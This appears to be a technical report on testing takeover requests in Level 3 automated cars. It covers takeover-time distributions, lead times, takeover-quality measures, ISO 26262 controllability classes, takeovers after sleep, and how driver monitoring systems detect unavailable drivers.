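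| | Median 3 s | Median 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 s | 5.1 s |
| 95th percentile | 6.8 s | 10.2 s |
| 99th percentile | 9.6 s | 14.4 s |
| Share slower than 7 s | 4.5% | 19% |
| Share slower than 10 s | 0.8% | 5.5% |

The first group just meets a requirement that 99% of drivers take over within 10 seconds. The second group's median is a second and a half longer, but seven times as many of its drivers are late. A tester who knew only the means, 3.4 and 5.1 seconds, could easily conclude that both groups had plenty of time.

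Publishing the standard deviation as well does not solve this if the reader assumes a bell curve. For the first group, with a mean of 3.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8, a bell curve implies that about one driver in 7,400 takes longer than 10 seconds, while a log-normal distribution implies one in 125.

Real takeover times may have even longer tails. At the London site of the UK trial, the times after handheld Tetris had a median of 3.74 seconds, a mean of 4.58 and a standard deviation of 3.18, which gives a *σ* of about 0.63. The log-normal formula then puts roughly 6% of takeovers past 10 seconds. A formula is least reliable in the extreme tail, where few observations are available to check it, so a tester should count the late drivers directly wherever the sample is large enough.

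The best-known figure in the field is 2.72 seconds, the average of 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. Those means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some later work treats the average as a safety limit. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), for example, cites it as the minimum time a driver generally needs to regain control safely. But in a skewed distribution with that mean, around four drivers in ten take longer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show how much lead time is safe, because outliers cause the collisions.

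Published average takeover times leave out drivers who never respond, so they understate how long drivers need. If two drivers in a hundred sleep through the request to take over, the mean covers only the other 98, and the 99th percentile can only be reported as longer than the trial's time limit, such as 30 seconds.

### Time needed against time given

The 10 seconds in these examples is a fixed lead time, but a real system gives more warning of planned events than of unplanned ones. The tester therefore has to compare two distributions, the times that drivers need (*N*) and the lead times that the system gives (*S*). If the two are independent, the chance that a driver is late is

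> P(N > S) = Σ P(S = *s*) × P(N > *s*)

which means taking each lead time in turn, multiplying how often it occurs by the share of drivers who are too slow for it, and adding up the results. Suppose that drivers have a median of 3 seconds and a *σ* of 0.5, and that a system gives three lead times:

| Lead time | Share of requests | Drivers too slow | Late takeovers as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
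| 20 s | 80% | 0.007% | 0.006% |
| 10 s | 15% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| 5 s | 5% | 15% | 0.77% |
| All | 100% | | 0.9% |

About one driver in 110 is late, and the rare 5-second requests cause 86% of these failures. The average lead time is almost 18 seconds. If every request gave exactly that much, only about one driver in 5,000 would be late.

Some cars give much less than 5 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. No group of drivers in the 129 studies had a mean takeover time that short. A warning this late is hardly better than no warning for a supervising driver, and it would be useless for a fallback user.

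Drivers also need time to avoid the hazard after they take over. A driver who first touches the brake 9.9 seconds after a request, with the obstacle 10 seconds away, will crash despite having responded in time. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the lead time into the takeover time and a buffer for the manoeuvre. They subtracted the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the lead times that researchers had recommended, which left an average buffer of 6 seconds. In one experiment they reviewed, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a set rate. If the manoeuvre takes 4 of the 10 seconds, the driver must act within 6. In the two groups above, 8% and 28% of drivers would then be late, instead of 0.8% and 5.5%.

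#### Drivers take longer when they have longer

The time drivers need depends on the time they get, as extreme cases show, although the sum above assumes it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another with a 60-second countdown in which they took 19.8 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) examined handovers without any hazard. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulator at 70 mph. Drivers with another task were slower and varied more.

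A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors, adjusts the seat and finishes the sentence they were reading, so the 25.7 seconds do not prove that this driver would have missed a 10-second deadline. But such a slow response would be worrying if the car used the same signal for a planned exit and a failing sensor, because the driver could mistake the sensor failure for a planned exit.

Six experiments that Liang and colleagues list, each of which varied the lead time, suggest how strong the effect is within the range that matters for safety:

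| Speed | Lead times tested | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |

In the steepest case, drivers used 0.8 seconds of the extra 2, and in the others much less. A longer lead time therefore helps, because most of the added time remains as margin. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable buffer. This is promising, but the least proven inputs to such a prediction are the camera and heart-rate signals that would show how distracted a driver is.

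Part of the effect may come from how researchers count takeovers. A driver 4 seconds from an obstacle can't record a takeover time of 6 seconds, so a study that omits drivers who crash keeps only the quick ones. If drivers had a median takeover time of 3 seconds and behaved the same way at every lead time, dropping the late ones would give a mean of 2.5 seconds at a 4-second lead time and 3.2 seconds at an 8-second one. This can't be the whole explanation, because 28% of drivers would have to be late at the 4-second lead time, but it is a reason to check how many takeovers each study discarded.

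The link between the two times can work in either direction. If both follow log-normal distributions, the chance of a late takeover is

> P(N > S) = Φ((ln *m*ₙ − ln *m*ₛ) / √(*σ*ₙ² + *σ*ₛ² − 2*ρσ*ₙ*σ*ₛ))

where the subscripts n and s mark the time needed and the lead time, and *ρ* is the correlation between their logarithms. Take drivers with a median of 3 seconds and a *σ* of 0.5, and lead times with a median of 10 seconds and a *σ* of 0.3. If the two are independent, 1.9% of takeovers are late. If drivers hurry when time is short, so that *ρ* is 0.5, the figure falls to 0.3%. But a situation such as sudden heavy rain may shorten the lead time and slow the driver down as well. If *ρ* is −0.5, 4.3% are late. A tester can avoid guessing at *ρ* by measuring takeover time separately at each lead time, in the conditions that produce it.

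### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which kept the drivers, simulator and timing method broadly the same. Their averages are a useful baseline, although each draws on between 4 and 17 studies.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer against shorter lead time | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
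| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against none | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that is not in the hands, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

Holding a device has the clearest practical consequence. Moving the arms from a task back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the signal, so a tablet fixed to the dashboard is safer than a phone in the hand. The size of the effect is less certain. A statistical model that controlled for urgency and several other factors estimated that a handheld device adds about 0.6 seconds, raising the mean takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds in an urgent situation. Even a small increase in the mean can matter, because the slowest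 responses become slower too.

Adding a sound or vibration to a warning light greatly shortens takeover time, and Regulation 157 already requires it. Further refinements help little. For instance, warnings that pointed towards the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time.

The second large synthesis, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation and has a summary by NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time available, by 1.8% for each extra second, and that a takeover request shortens the response. But they found that takeover time fell by 10.8% with each step up in traffic volume and was 36.7% longer after urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for both traffic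 and urgency.

The findings on urgency may conflict partly because researchers define it differently. Zhang and colleagues classed a situation as highly urgent if a collision was at most eight seconds away or if the experimenters had told drivers to react as fast as possible. An "urgent request" could instead mean one with an urgent style of warning. The traffic results are harder to reconcile. Heavy traffic can make an idle driver more alert, but it also gives the driver more to check before changing lanes. One experiment in the Delft review found that young drivers without a task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Because findings conflict on whether heavy traffic lengthens or shortens these times, a manufacturer should measure the effect for its own system.

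Across six studies that compared younger with older drivers, in one case averaging 20 and 70 years old, takeover times differed by an average of only 0.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate by acting promptly even when there is no hurry and by getting less absorbed in other tasks. In another experiment in the Delft review, however, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds in an unhurried situation, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers. The small average difference may not hold for the oldest drivers, and researchers have called for tests of drivers over 80. The UK trial excluded anyone who wore glasses, so it could not measure the delay when a driver has to swap reading glasses for distance glasses.

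### How far to trust the figures

The oldest objection to these numbers is that they come from simulators. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) tested this objection in *Transition to Manual* by comparing drivers in a simulator with drivers of a Tesla on the road. The two distributions of takeover times correlated strongly, which supports using simulators to compare conditions. But the road drivers were faster, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues note in their summary of the road research.

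Other real-world figures show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues found an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies. But manufacturers usually employ trained test drivers who watch the road, whereas a fallback user may be watching a film. The gap may have more to do with the people than with the setting, so it would be rash to conclude that simulator results err on the side of caution.

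Volunteers are generally more alert than ordinary drivers because they know they are in an experiment and that a request to take over will come, usually within minutes. The car drove itself for at most four minutes at a time in the UK trial, and for at most one minute before the request in the Delft simulator. Real automated drives can last an hour. The Dutch assessors kept checking their mirrors throughout, which one of them attributed to his profession. Longer drives are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because an hour of automation may yield only one takeover.

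A few researchers test drivers who are far from alert. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports an experiment in which a simulated car reclined the seat to 45 degrees and told some participants that they could sleep, then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Such experiments help set lead times for future systems that permit sleep. At present, the monitoring system is supposed to detect sleeping drivers, but takeover trials should include drowsy drivers who are still awake, because the system may well class them as available.

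Repetition is easier to correct for. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers took over under several conditions, and the second takeover was on average one second faster than the first. Road trials have also found that drivers get faster from ride to ride. Later trials are closer to everyday use for someone who commutes with the system and so gets regular practice, but an owner may go weeks between takeover requests, and a person in a hire car gets their first request with no practice.

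Practice greatly reduces the share of drivers who take too long. If practised drivers have a median of 3 seconds and first-time drivers 4, with the same *σ* of 0.5, the share who fail to take over within a 10-second lead time is 0.8% for practised drivers and 3.3% for first-time drivers. When a test pools eight takeovers per driver, seven of every eight are practised. Its report should give the results for first attempts separately, and a manufacturer that relies on the later ones should explain how its customers will get their practice.

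## Judging whether the takeover was good enough

A driver can respond in time and still crash, as the Hyundai driver in Philadelphia did. To count such a response as a failure, a tester has to measure what the car does after the driver acts and set limits for what is acceptable.

Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature but no accepted criterion for judging a takeover. They warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions. Six measures cover most of what matters for safety.

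### Six measures

Collisions are the clearest failures, and testers usually count leaving the road or losing control of the car as failures too. Because collisions are rare, testers also measure how close each driver came to one. If one takeover in 200 ends in a crash, a trial of 50 takeovers has a 78% chance of having none.

The usual measure of closeness is the time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

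> TTC = *d* / *Δv*

where *d* is the gap and *Δv* the closing speed. A car 60 metres behind a stopped lorry at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The tester keeps the lowest value of the whole manoeuvre. For a driver who brakes steadily at *a* and stops a distance *D* short of a stationary obstacle, that minimum is normally

> minimum TTC = √(2*D* / *a*)

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 5 metres short of an obstacle has a minimum time to collision of 1.3 seconds. Braking harder from the same point leaves a larger gap and makes that minimum longer, which counts as a better score. Liang and colleagues cite the objection that a long minimum often comes from abrupt braking, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the car behind.

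Peak braking and steering show how severe the manoeuvre was. Tyres have limited grip for braking and turning combined, so the tester combines the two accelerations as √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²), where *a*ₓ acts along the car and *a*ᵧ across it. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² while swerving at 6 m/s² needs 8.5 m/s² from the tyres, which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one.

Lane deviation shows how well the driver keeps the car in its lane. It is usually measured as the standard deviation of lateral position, which shows how much the car weaves. A driver who steadily hugs the lane marking scores almost zero, so the tester also needs the largest distance from the lane centre and a count of unintended line crossings. If the driver has to change lanes, measurement starts once the car has reached its new lane.

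Mirror checks matter because a fallback user who has been reading doesn't know what traffic is behind. They are measured as the share of lane changes in which the driver looked in the side mirror and over the shoulder before the car began to move across. An eye tracker or video can record these looks, but neither proves that the driver noticed the traffic.

The last measure is the time until steering is steady again. The tester records how much each driver weaves in ordinary manual driving, then finds when the weaving after a takeover returns to within a set band of that level and stays there. This settling time depends largely on the width of the band. Suppose a driver weaves three times as much as usual at first, and the excess halves every 7 seconds. The weaving comes within 50% of normal after 14 seconds, but takes about 30 seconds to come within 10%. A settling time published without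 its band is hard to interpret, and a recording that stops 10 seconds after the takeover would be too short to measure either time.

### Five seconds against seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested two lead times and measured both the speed and the quality of drivers' takeovers. The participants were 32 BMW employees in a simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while they searched for a target shape on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved away, uncovering a crash in the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. The middle lane was empty, so the best response was to check the mirrors and move over. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning.

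| | 5 s | 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration of the manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 5 seconds to take over acted sooner, but they braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spots less. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder, so a car in the blind spot could have caused collisions in both groups.

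A driver who brakes a second later can still have a larger safety margin if the takeover request comes two seconds earlier. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and both brake at 6 m/s². The first gets the request 5 seconds before reaching the obstacle and brakes 2.06 seconds later, with 98 metres left. The car stops 5 metres short, and the formula gives a minimum time to collision of 1.3 seconds. The second gets the request 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle and brakes 3.10 seconds later, with 130 metres left. That car stops 37 metres short, with a minimum time to collision of 3.5 seconds.

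The groups were small, with 15 and 13 drivers after exclusions, and the difference in peak acceleration between them could easily be due to chance. The comparison with manual driving is stronger. Drivers who had 7 seconds to take over braked and steered about twice as hard as manual drivers who had only 5, so the extra two seconds did not make up for having been disengaged from driving.

Later research supports the finding that short lead times harm quality. Liang and colleagues list ten later experiments, nine of which recommend a lead time of 7 seconds or more. They also cite a review by McDonald and colleagues, which also found that lead time affects the outcome of a takeover as well as its speed. 7 seconds has become a common choice in experiments, but the evidence that it is enough is weaker. In five of the nine experiments, the recommended lead time was the longest the researchers tried,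 and two others tested only one. Such results can show that a shorter time is worse, but they can't rule out further gains from a longer one.

### A pass or fail rule fixed in advance

With six measures and a choice of limits for each, a tester who picks the limits after seeing the data can make almost any system pass. The rule therefore has to exist before the first driver sits down. For the Level 3 motorway system, it might read:

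A takeover fails if the driver does not act within the lead time, the car hits something or leaves its lane unintentionally, the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, the driver brakes harder than 5 m/s², or the driver changes lane without first looking in the mirror. Recording continues for 30 seconds after the takeover.

One breach is enough to fail. Liang and colleagues instead propose a composite score, a weighted combination of measures such as reaction time, minimum time to collision, and the driver's comfort and workload. That could help engineers compare two designs, but it is a poor fit for a safety test because a comfortable ride could offset a near miss.

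The limit of 1.5 seconds is a choice, and others are defensible. Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, trace the idea to a threshold of 1 second from 1972 and list later proposals of 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 seconds. To see how much the choice matters, take a car at 130 km/h that requests a takeover 10 seconds before a blocked lane and does not slow down by itself. A driver who brakes steadily at *a* keeps the time to collision above a threshold *c* only by starting to brake no later than

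> *t* = *S* − *v* / (2*a*) − *ac*² / (2*v*)

after the request, where *S* is the lead time and *v* the speed. The middle term is the cost of stopping at all, and the last is the cost of the safety margin. Suppose that drivers brake at 5 m/s², the most that the rule allows, and that their takeover times have a median of 3 seconds and a *σ* of 0.5, as in the previous section.

| Criterion | Latest moment to start braking | Drivers who fail |
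|---|---|---|
| Act within the 10 s lead time | 10 s | 0.8% |
| Avoid a collision | 6.4 s | 6.5% |
| Time to collision of at least 1 s | 6.3 s | 6.8% |
| At least 1.5 s | 6.2 s | 7.2% |
| At least 2.5 s | 6.0 s | 8.5% |
| At least 4 s | 5.3 s | 13% |

The strictest threshold produces nearly twice as many failures as the mildest. Judging drivers by lead time alone makes a much bigger difference, because about seven in eight of the drivers who hit the obstacle would pass. Some of them could avoid it by braking harder, but that would exceed the 5 m/s² limit.

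Naujoks and colleagues point out that drivers often fall below such thresholds in situations that are not dangerous. A manual comparison group like the one in the 2013 experiment helps testers detect this problem. If many attentive drivers fail the rule in the same scenario, either the limits are too strict or the scenario is too hard for people, and the tester should find out which before the main trial.

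### Trained observers

Thresholds can miss failures that a person would see at once, such as a driver hesitating halfway through a lane change. Naujoks and colleagues developed the Take-Over Controllability Rating (TOC-Rating), in which trained raters watch video of the road, the controls and the driver, and score the takeover from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | Nothing to note |
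| 2–3 | Imprecision | Taking over with one hand, jerky steering |
| 4–6 | Driving error | Crossing a lane marking by mistake, no mirror check before a lane change |
| 7–9 | Endangerment | A near crash, or a conflict that takes unusually strong action to resolve |
| 10 | Not controllable | Collision, leaving the road, loss of control |

Raters start with the worst category and work down, and the worst event sets the minimum score. They judge the driver and the car together. If the takeover request comes so late that only violent braking can prevent a crash, the rater codes an error even though the driver did everything possible. This is appropriate for a test of the system because the manufacturer chose the lead time.

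Raters may count only what happened, not what could have happened. If a driver changes into an empty lane without checking it, they count a driving error but not an endangerment, because there was no one to hit. A tester who wants to know whether such lane changes would end in collisions has to put a car in the next lane.

Agreement between raters depends on training, which takes about three hours. The standard statistic is weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Five raters who scored 45 takeovers with an early version averaged only 0.44. After the researchers clarified the categories, two of the five scored the same videos again and reached 0.88. A fairer test used three other raters and 66 different drivers, who had to avoid a broken-down car with 7 seconds' warning after 50 minutes of automation. Agreement on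 the five categories was 0.67, and the raters' scores differed by more than three points in six of the 66 cases.

In the same 66 takeovers, how quickly drivers reacted was only weakly related to how well they were rated. Ratings correlated at 0.67 with peak sideways acceleration, but at only 0.33 with the time until the driver braked. They had no statistically reliable link with the time until the driver's hands reached the wheel or the time until the first steering movement. Part of the first correlation arises because raters could see the car lurch sideways in the video, but they could also see how soon each driver reacted.

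Experience alone does not make someone a good judge of controllability. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience of assistance systems. Both groups drove through the same eight critical situations in a simulator and rated how disturbing each one was. In seven of the eight, the experts' ratings varied as much as the others'. The experts tended to rate more severely, which could help to weed out bad designs early. They had no coding sheet, so the result is not evidence against the TOC-Rating. But it suggests that a manufacturer cannot replace a trial with ordinary drivers by asking a few specialists for their opinion.

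### The controllability classes of ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, already includes a scale for how many drivers can cope with a hazardous event. The standard covers dangers caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how controllable the event is. Together these ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development.

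| Class | Description | Drivers expected to avoid harm | ASIL for the most severe harm in a common situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

The percentages come from an annex to the standard. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the C2 entry, which applies when drivers or other road users are "usually able to avoid harm". It also notes that setting an ASIL requires engineers to make many assumptions. The classes are coarse. If 91% of drivers cope with one system and 98% with another, both are C2, although drivers fail to cope with the first four and a half times as often.

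The RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice, an industry guideline, sets out a test for controllability class C2. According to Galaske and colleagues, 20 ordinary drivers face the situation, the tester sets failure criteria based on objective measures, and the system passes if no driver fails any of them. Even if all 20 succeed, the result supports only the claim that about 85% of drivers could control the situation.

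ISO 26262's controllability classes fit Level 3 awkwardly. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) observe in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the classes assume an attentive driver. The standard also deals with malfunctions, while a related one, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but reach their limits, as when a Level 3 car meets roadworks. Testers who apply the ISO 26262 percentages to ordinary takeover requests are therefore using them outside that standard's scope.

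Engineers usually assume the worst when drivers may not be paying attention. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3, the worst, from Level 3 upwards. A study of lane-centring systems for NHTSA also rated a Level 3 example C3, because the driver may not be engaged enough to step in and an alert may come too late. For Level 2, the study assessed each hazard with the driver engaged and with the driver not engaged. An unexpected loss of lane centring called for ASIL B if the driver was engaged and ASIL D if not.

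Assuming C3 is prudent when deciding how carefully to build the steering, but it doesn't show whether the takeover request works, because a design in which 89% of drivers cope and one in which none do are both in that class. Shinde and colleagues propose stricter evidence for driverless cars, whose fallback is a machine. They would require any claimed class to come with the definition of failure, the conditions, the sample size and the lower end of the confidence interval. The same requirement would suit claims about fallback users.

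### Secondary tasks can harm quality without slowing the driver

What a driver was doing before a takeover affects its quality in ways that takeover time does not measure. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues reviewed experiments on tasks such as reading and texting and concluded that visually demanding tasks seem to affect the quality of the driver's response more than its speed.

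In one experiment, watching a video or reading the news on the car's central display did not significantly delay the takeover, but those drivers then kept their lane less well than drivers who had no task. In another, takeover times did not differ significantly between a visual search task and a memory task, but more drivers crashed after the visual search. In a third, drivers who had been texting on a hand-held tablet got their hands to the wheel 0.45 seconds later than those using a mounted one. Their total takeover time was not reliably longer, but they handled the car worse.

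Other experiments found no effect on quality, and in one, drivers on the phone braked sooner. The review attributes some of the conflict to differences in test design. Most of these studies were also small. The 2025 UK trial supports the general point, since some London drivers who took over quickly did so with the game still running.

Researchers report crash rates much less often than takeover times, and the rates depend heavily on the test. Simulator experiments with simple scenarios and no secondary task tend to produce fewer crashes. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence that drivers took over well unless the study also describes how hard the scenario was and what the drivers were doing before the takeover request.

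### Takeovers after sleep

The difference between how quickly and how well drivers take over is clearest after sleep. People who have just woken go through a period of impaired thinking called sleep inertia, which can outlast the takeover. *Resync* (2021) summarises experiments by Wörle and colleagues in which drivers reacted about 3 seconds more slowly after sleep. A lead time of 60 seconds appeared sufficient, but with 15 seconds performance was significantly impaired. *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021) reports a further experiment, which used brain recordings to confirm that drivers were asleep and found takeovers in the "driving errors" band of the TOC-Rating.

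If a three-second delay raises the median takeover time from 3 to 6 seconds and *σ* stays at 0.5, 15% of drivers miss a 10-second deadline, compared with 0.8% of those who were awake. Drivers who meet the deadline may still drive badly.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) confirms that sleep harms driving, but suggests that the sleepiest drivers aren't always the slowest. Its 24 participants, who had slept about four hours the night before, had chances to nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes before the takeover request. The length of the nap made little difference, but the sleep stage just before the alarm mattered more. Takeover times rose most after the lightest stage, while after deeper sleep the researchers found only a trend that could be due to chance. However, drivers made more errors after deeper sleep.

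Drivers woken from deep sleep may find the button quickly without being ready to drive. After deep sleep, participants' hearts beat faster, as if they were under stress, while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep. The brain recordings suggest that a tester who measured only reaction time would be wrong to conclude that light dozing is the greater danger.

The sample was small, and the researchers could not assign sleep stages to people. The takeover also took place on a straight, empty road, so the results probably understate the danger in traffic. Even so, they are a reason not to treat the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 as a safeguard when the car fails to detect that the driver is asleep.

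### How a time limit can reward the wrong design

If a regulator required drivers to act within 3 seconds on average, the 5-second design in the 2013 experiment would pass, with a mean braking time of 2.06 seconds, and the 7-second design would fail, with 3.10 seconds. A manufacturer could then improve its result by warning drivers later, although its customers would brake harder and end up closer to the obstacle.

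A better time measure is how much time remains after the driver acts. In that experiment, drivers had an average of 2.9 seconds left after their first deliberate action with the short warning and 4.1 seconds with the long one, so this measure ranks the designs correctly. But it misses drivers who act early and swerve into another car. The main result should therefore be the share of all takeover requests that end in a takeover that meets every part of the pass or fail rule.

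Time limits on the car, such as the 10-second wait in Regulation 157, give drivers no such incentive to hurry.

Longer warnings may also have drawbacks. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the lead time grows, reach a peak and then decline, though this curve has yet to be quantified. When the lead time is too short, drivers overreact and crash. Past the peak, safety mostly levels off, but the takeover becomes less efficient and less comfortable. Testers can check whether drivers treat very early requests as false alarms by counting how many ignore them.

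## Testing whether the car can tell that the driver is unavailable

A fallback user who has fallen asleep may need far more than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows for taking over, so the car has to detect that the driver is asleep before it needs them to take over. This is hard to test because the dangerous states are rare, testers can't safely produce some of them on demand, and testers may be unsure what state a driver is in.

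### From camera image to warning

Most driver monitoring systems use a small camera on the steering column, instrument cluster, mirror or windscreen pillar, and light the face with near-infrared lamps. People can't see this light, so the system works at night without dazzling the driver. In each image, software finds the face and locates points such as the corners of the eyes. From these it estimates which way the head is turned, how far the eyelids are open and where the eyes are pointing. It then matches the gaze to an area such as the road, a mirror or the driver's lap.

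*Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, by Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, describes two ways drivers look away: "owl" behaviour, in which they turn their head and their eyes follow, and "lizard" behaviour, in which they move mainly their eyes. A camera system that tracks only the head misses lizard behaviour, such as reading a phone propped just below the windscreen.

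A single image of closed eyes could show a blink or sleep, so the software also has to judge a sequence of images. One method uses a time buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills when they look back, after a delay of 0.1 seconds for the eyes to adapt. Suppose the buffer holds 2 seconds, and the driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 1 second and at the road for half a second. The first glance at the screen leaves 1 second in the buffer, and looking back at the road raises that to 1.4. The second glance leaves 0.4 seconds, and looking back raises that to 0.8. The third glance empties the buffer, and the car warns the driver 3.8 seconds after the first glance began, although no glance lasted longer than 1 second.

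A torque sensor in the steering column measures how hard someone twists the wheel. On a straight road, it may miss an attentive driver's light grip but register the weight of a sleeping driver's arm. Some steering wheels detect touch instead. A seat sensor detects weight, and a switch in the buckle detects a fastened belt. Darkness and sunglasses don't affect these sensors. They can show that someone is probably in the seat, but not that the person is awake.

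Some cars infer drowsiness from the person's driving, for example from fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. This can't work while the automation is steering, because the car is then making the corrections.

### The states to detect

"Unavailable" covers several conditions that leave different evidence. The definitions in the table come from the *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety.

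| State | Main evidence | Euro NCAP's definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No weight on the seat, belt undone, no face in view | Not among the scored states | A heavy bag can load the seat |
| Asleep | Closed eyes | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more; 1 to 2 seconds is a microsleep | Sunglasses hide the eyelids |
| Drowsy | Slow blinks, drooping eyelids | Above 7 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, or an equivalent | People show it differently |
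| Looking away | Direction of head and eyes | One glance of 3 to 4 seconds, or 10 seconds in total within 30 | Mirror checks look similar |
| Using a phone | Repeated glances to places where people hold phones | A type of repeated short distraction | A phone held up in front of the windscreen |
| Incapacitated | No response to warnings | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or gaze not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | Little data on sudden illness |
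| Eyes forward, mind elsewhere | Hardly any | None | Nothing obvious to see |

Most of these definitions describe something a camera can measure, which is only a sign of the driver's state. A driver who dozes with half-open eyes is asleep but does not meet the definition, and one who looks down may appear to have closed eyes. Palao and colleagues concede that the current approach cannot detect when a driver's mind wanders. The next section covers whether a driver who looks at the road is ready to act.

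The car may also need to respond differently depending on the driver's state. It should stop if the seat is empty, warn a driver who is using a phone, and suggest a break to a drowsy driver before they fall asleep. A single figure for "driver unavailability" would combine these states, so the tester should report each one separately.

### Misses, false alarms and delay

The miss rate is the share of episodes of unavailability that the system doesn't detect in time. Many documents give its complement, the detection rate, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate. A system that detects 95% of episodes in time has a miss rate of 5%.

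A false alarm rate can look very different as a share of cases than as a number per hour. If a system judges the driver once a minute and wrongly flags an available driver in 2% of cases, it raises about 1.2 false alarms an hour.

Detection delay is the time between the driver becoming unavailable and the car recognising it. The miss rate depends on how much delay the tester accepts. Suppose a system detects 70 of 100 sleep episodes within 3 seconds, another 20 within 10 seconds and 5 more after that. The miss rate is 30% with a 3-second limit, 10% with a 10-second limit and 5% with no limit. A published miss rate is therefore incomplete unless it states the time limit used.

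Part of the delay comes from the definition of sleep, which requires the driver's eyes to be closed for 3 seconds. At 130 km/h a car travels 108 metres in that time. Euro NCAP requires the emergency function, which can steer the car to a safe stop, to start within 5 seconds of its distinct warning. If that warning begins after 6 seconds of closed eyes, the car may travel almost 400 metres with the driver's eyes closed before the function starts.

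### Why frames and episodes give different scores

Developers often score their software on single video frames, because an hour of video at 25 frames a second gives them 90,000 test cases. But drivers experience warnings and missed warnings, each of which depends on many frames.

Suppose the software correctly recognises closed eyes in 95% of frames, and the car warns only after 3 seconds (75 frames) of unbroken closure. If the errors fall at random, the chance of 75 correct frames in a row is about 2%, so the car would miss nearly every sleeping driver at the 3-second mark. If the car instead warns when the software classifies the eyes as closed in at least 80% of the frames in a 3-second window, it detects almost all sleeping drivers.

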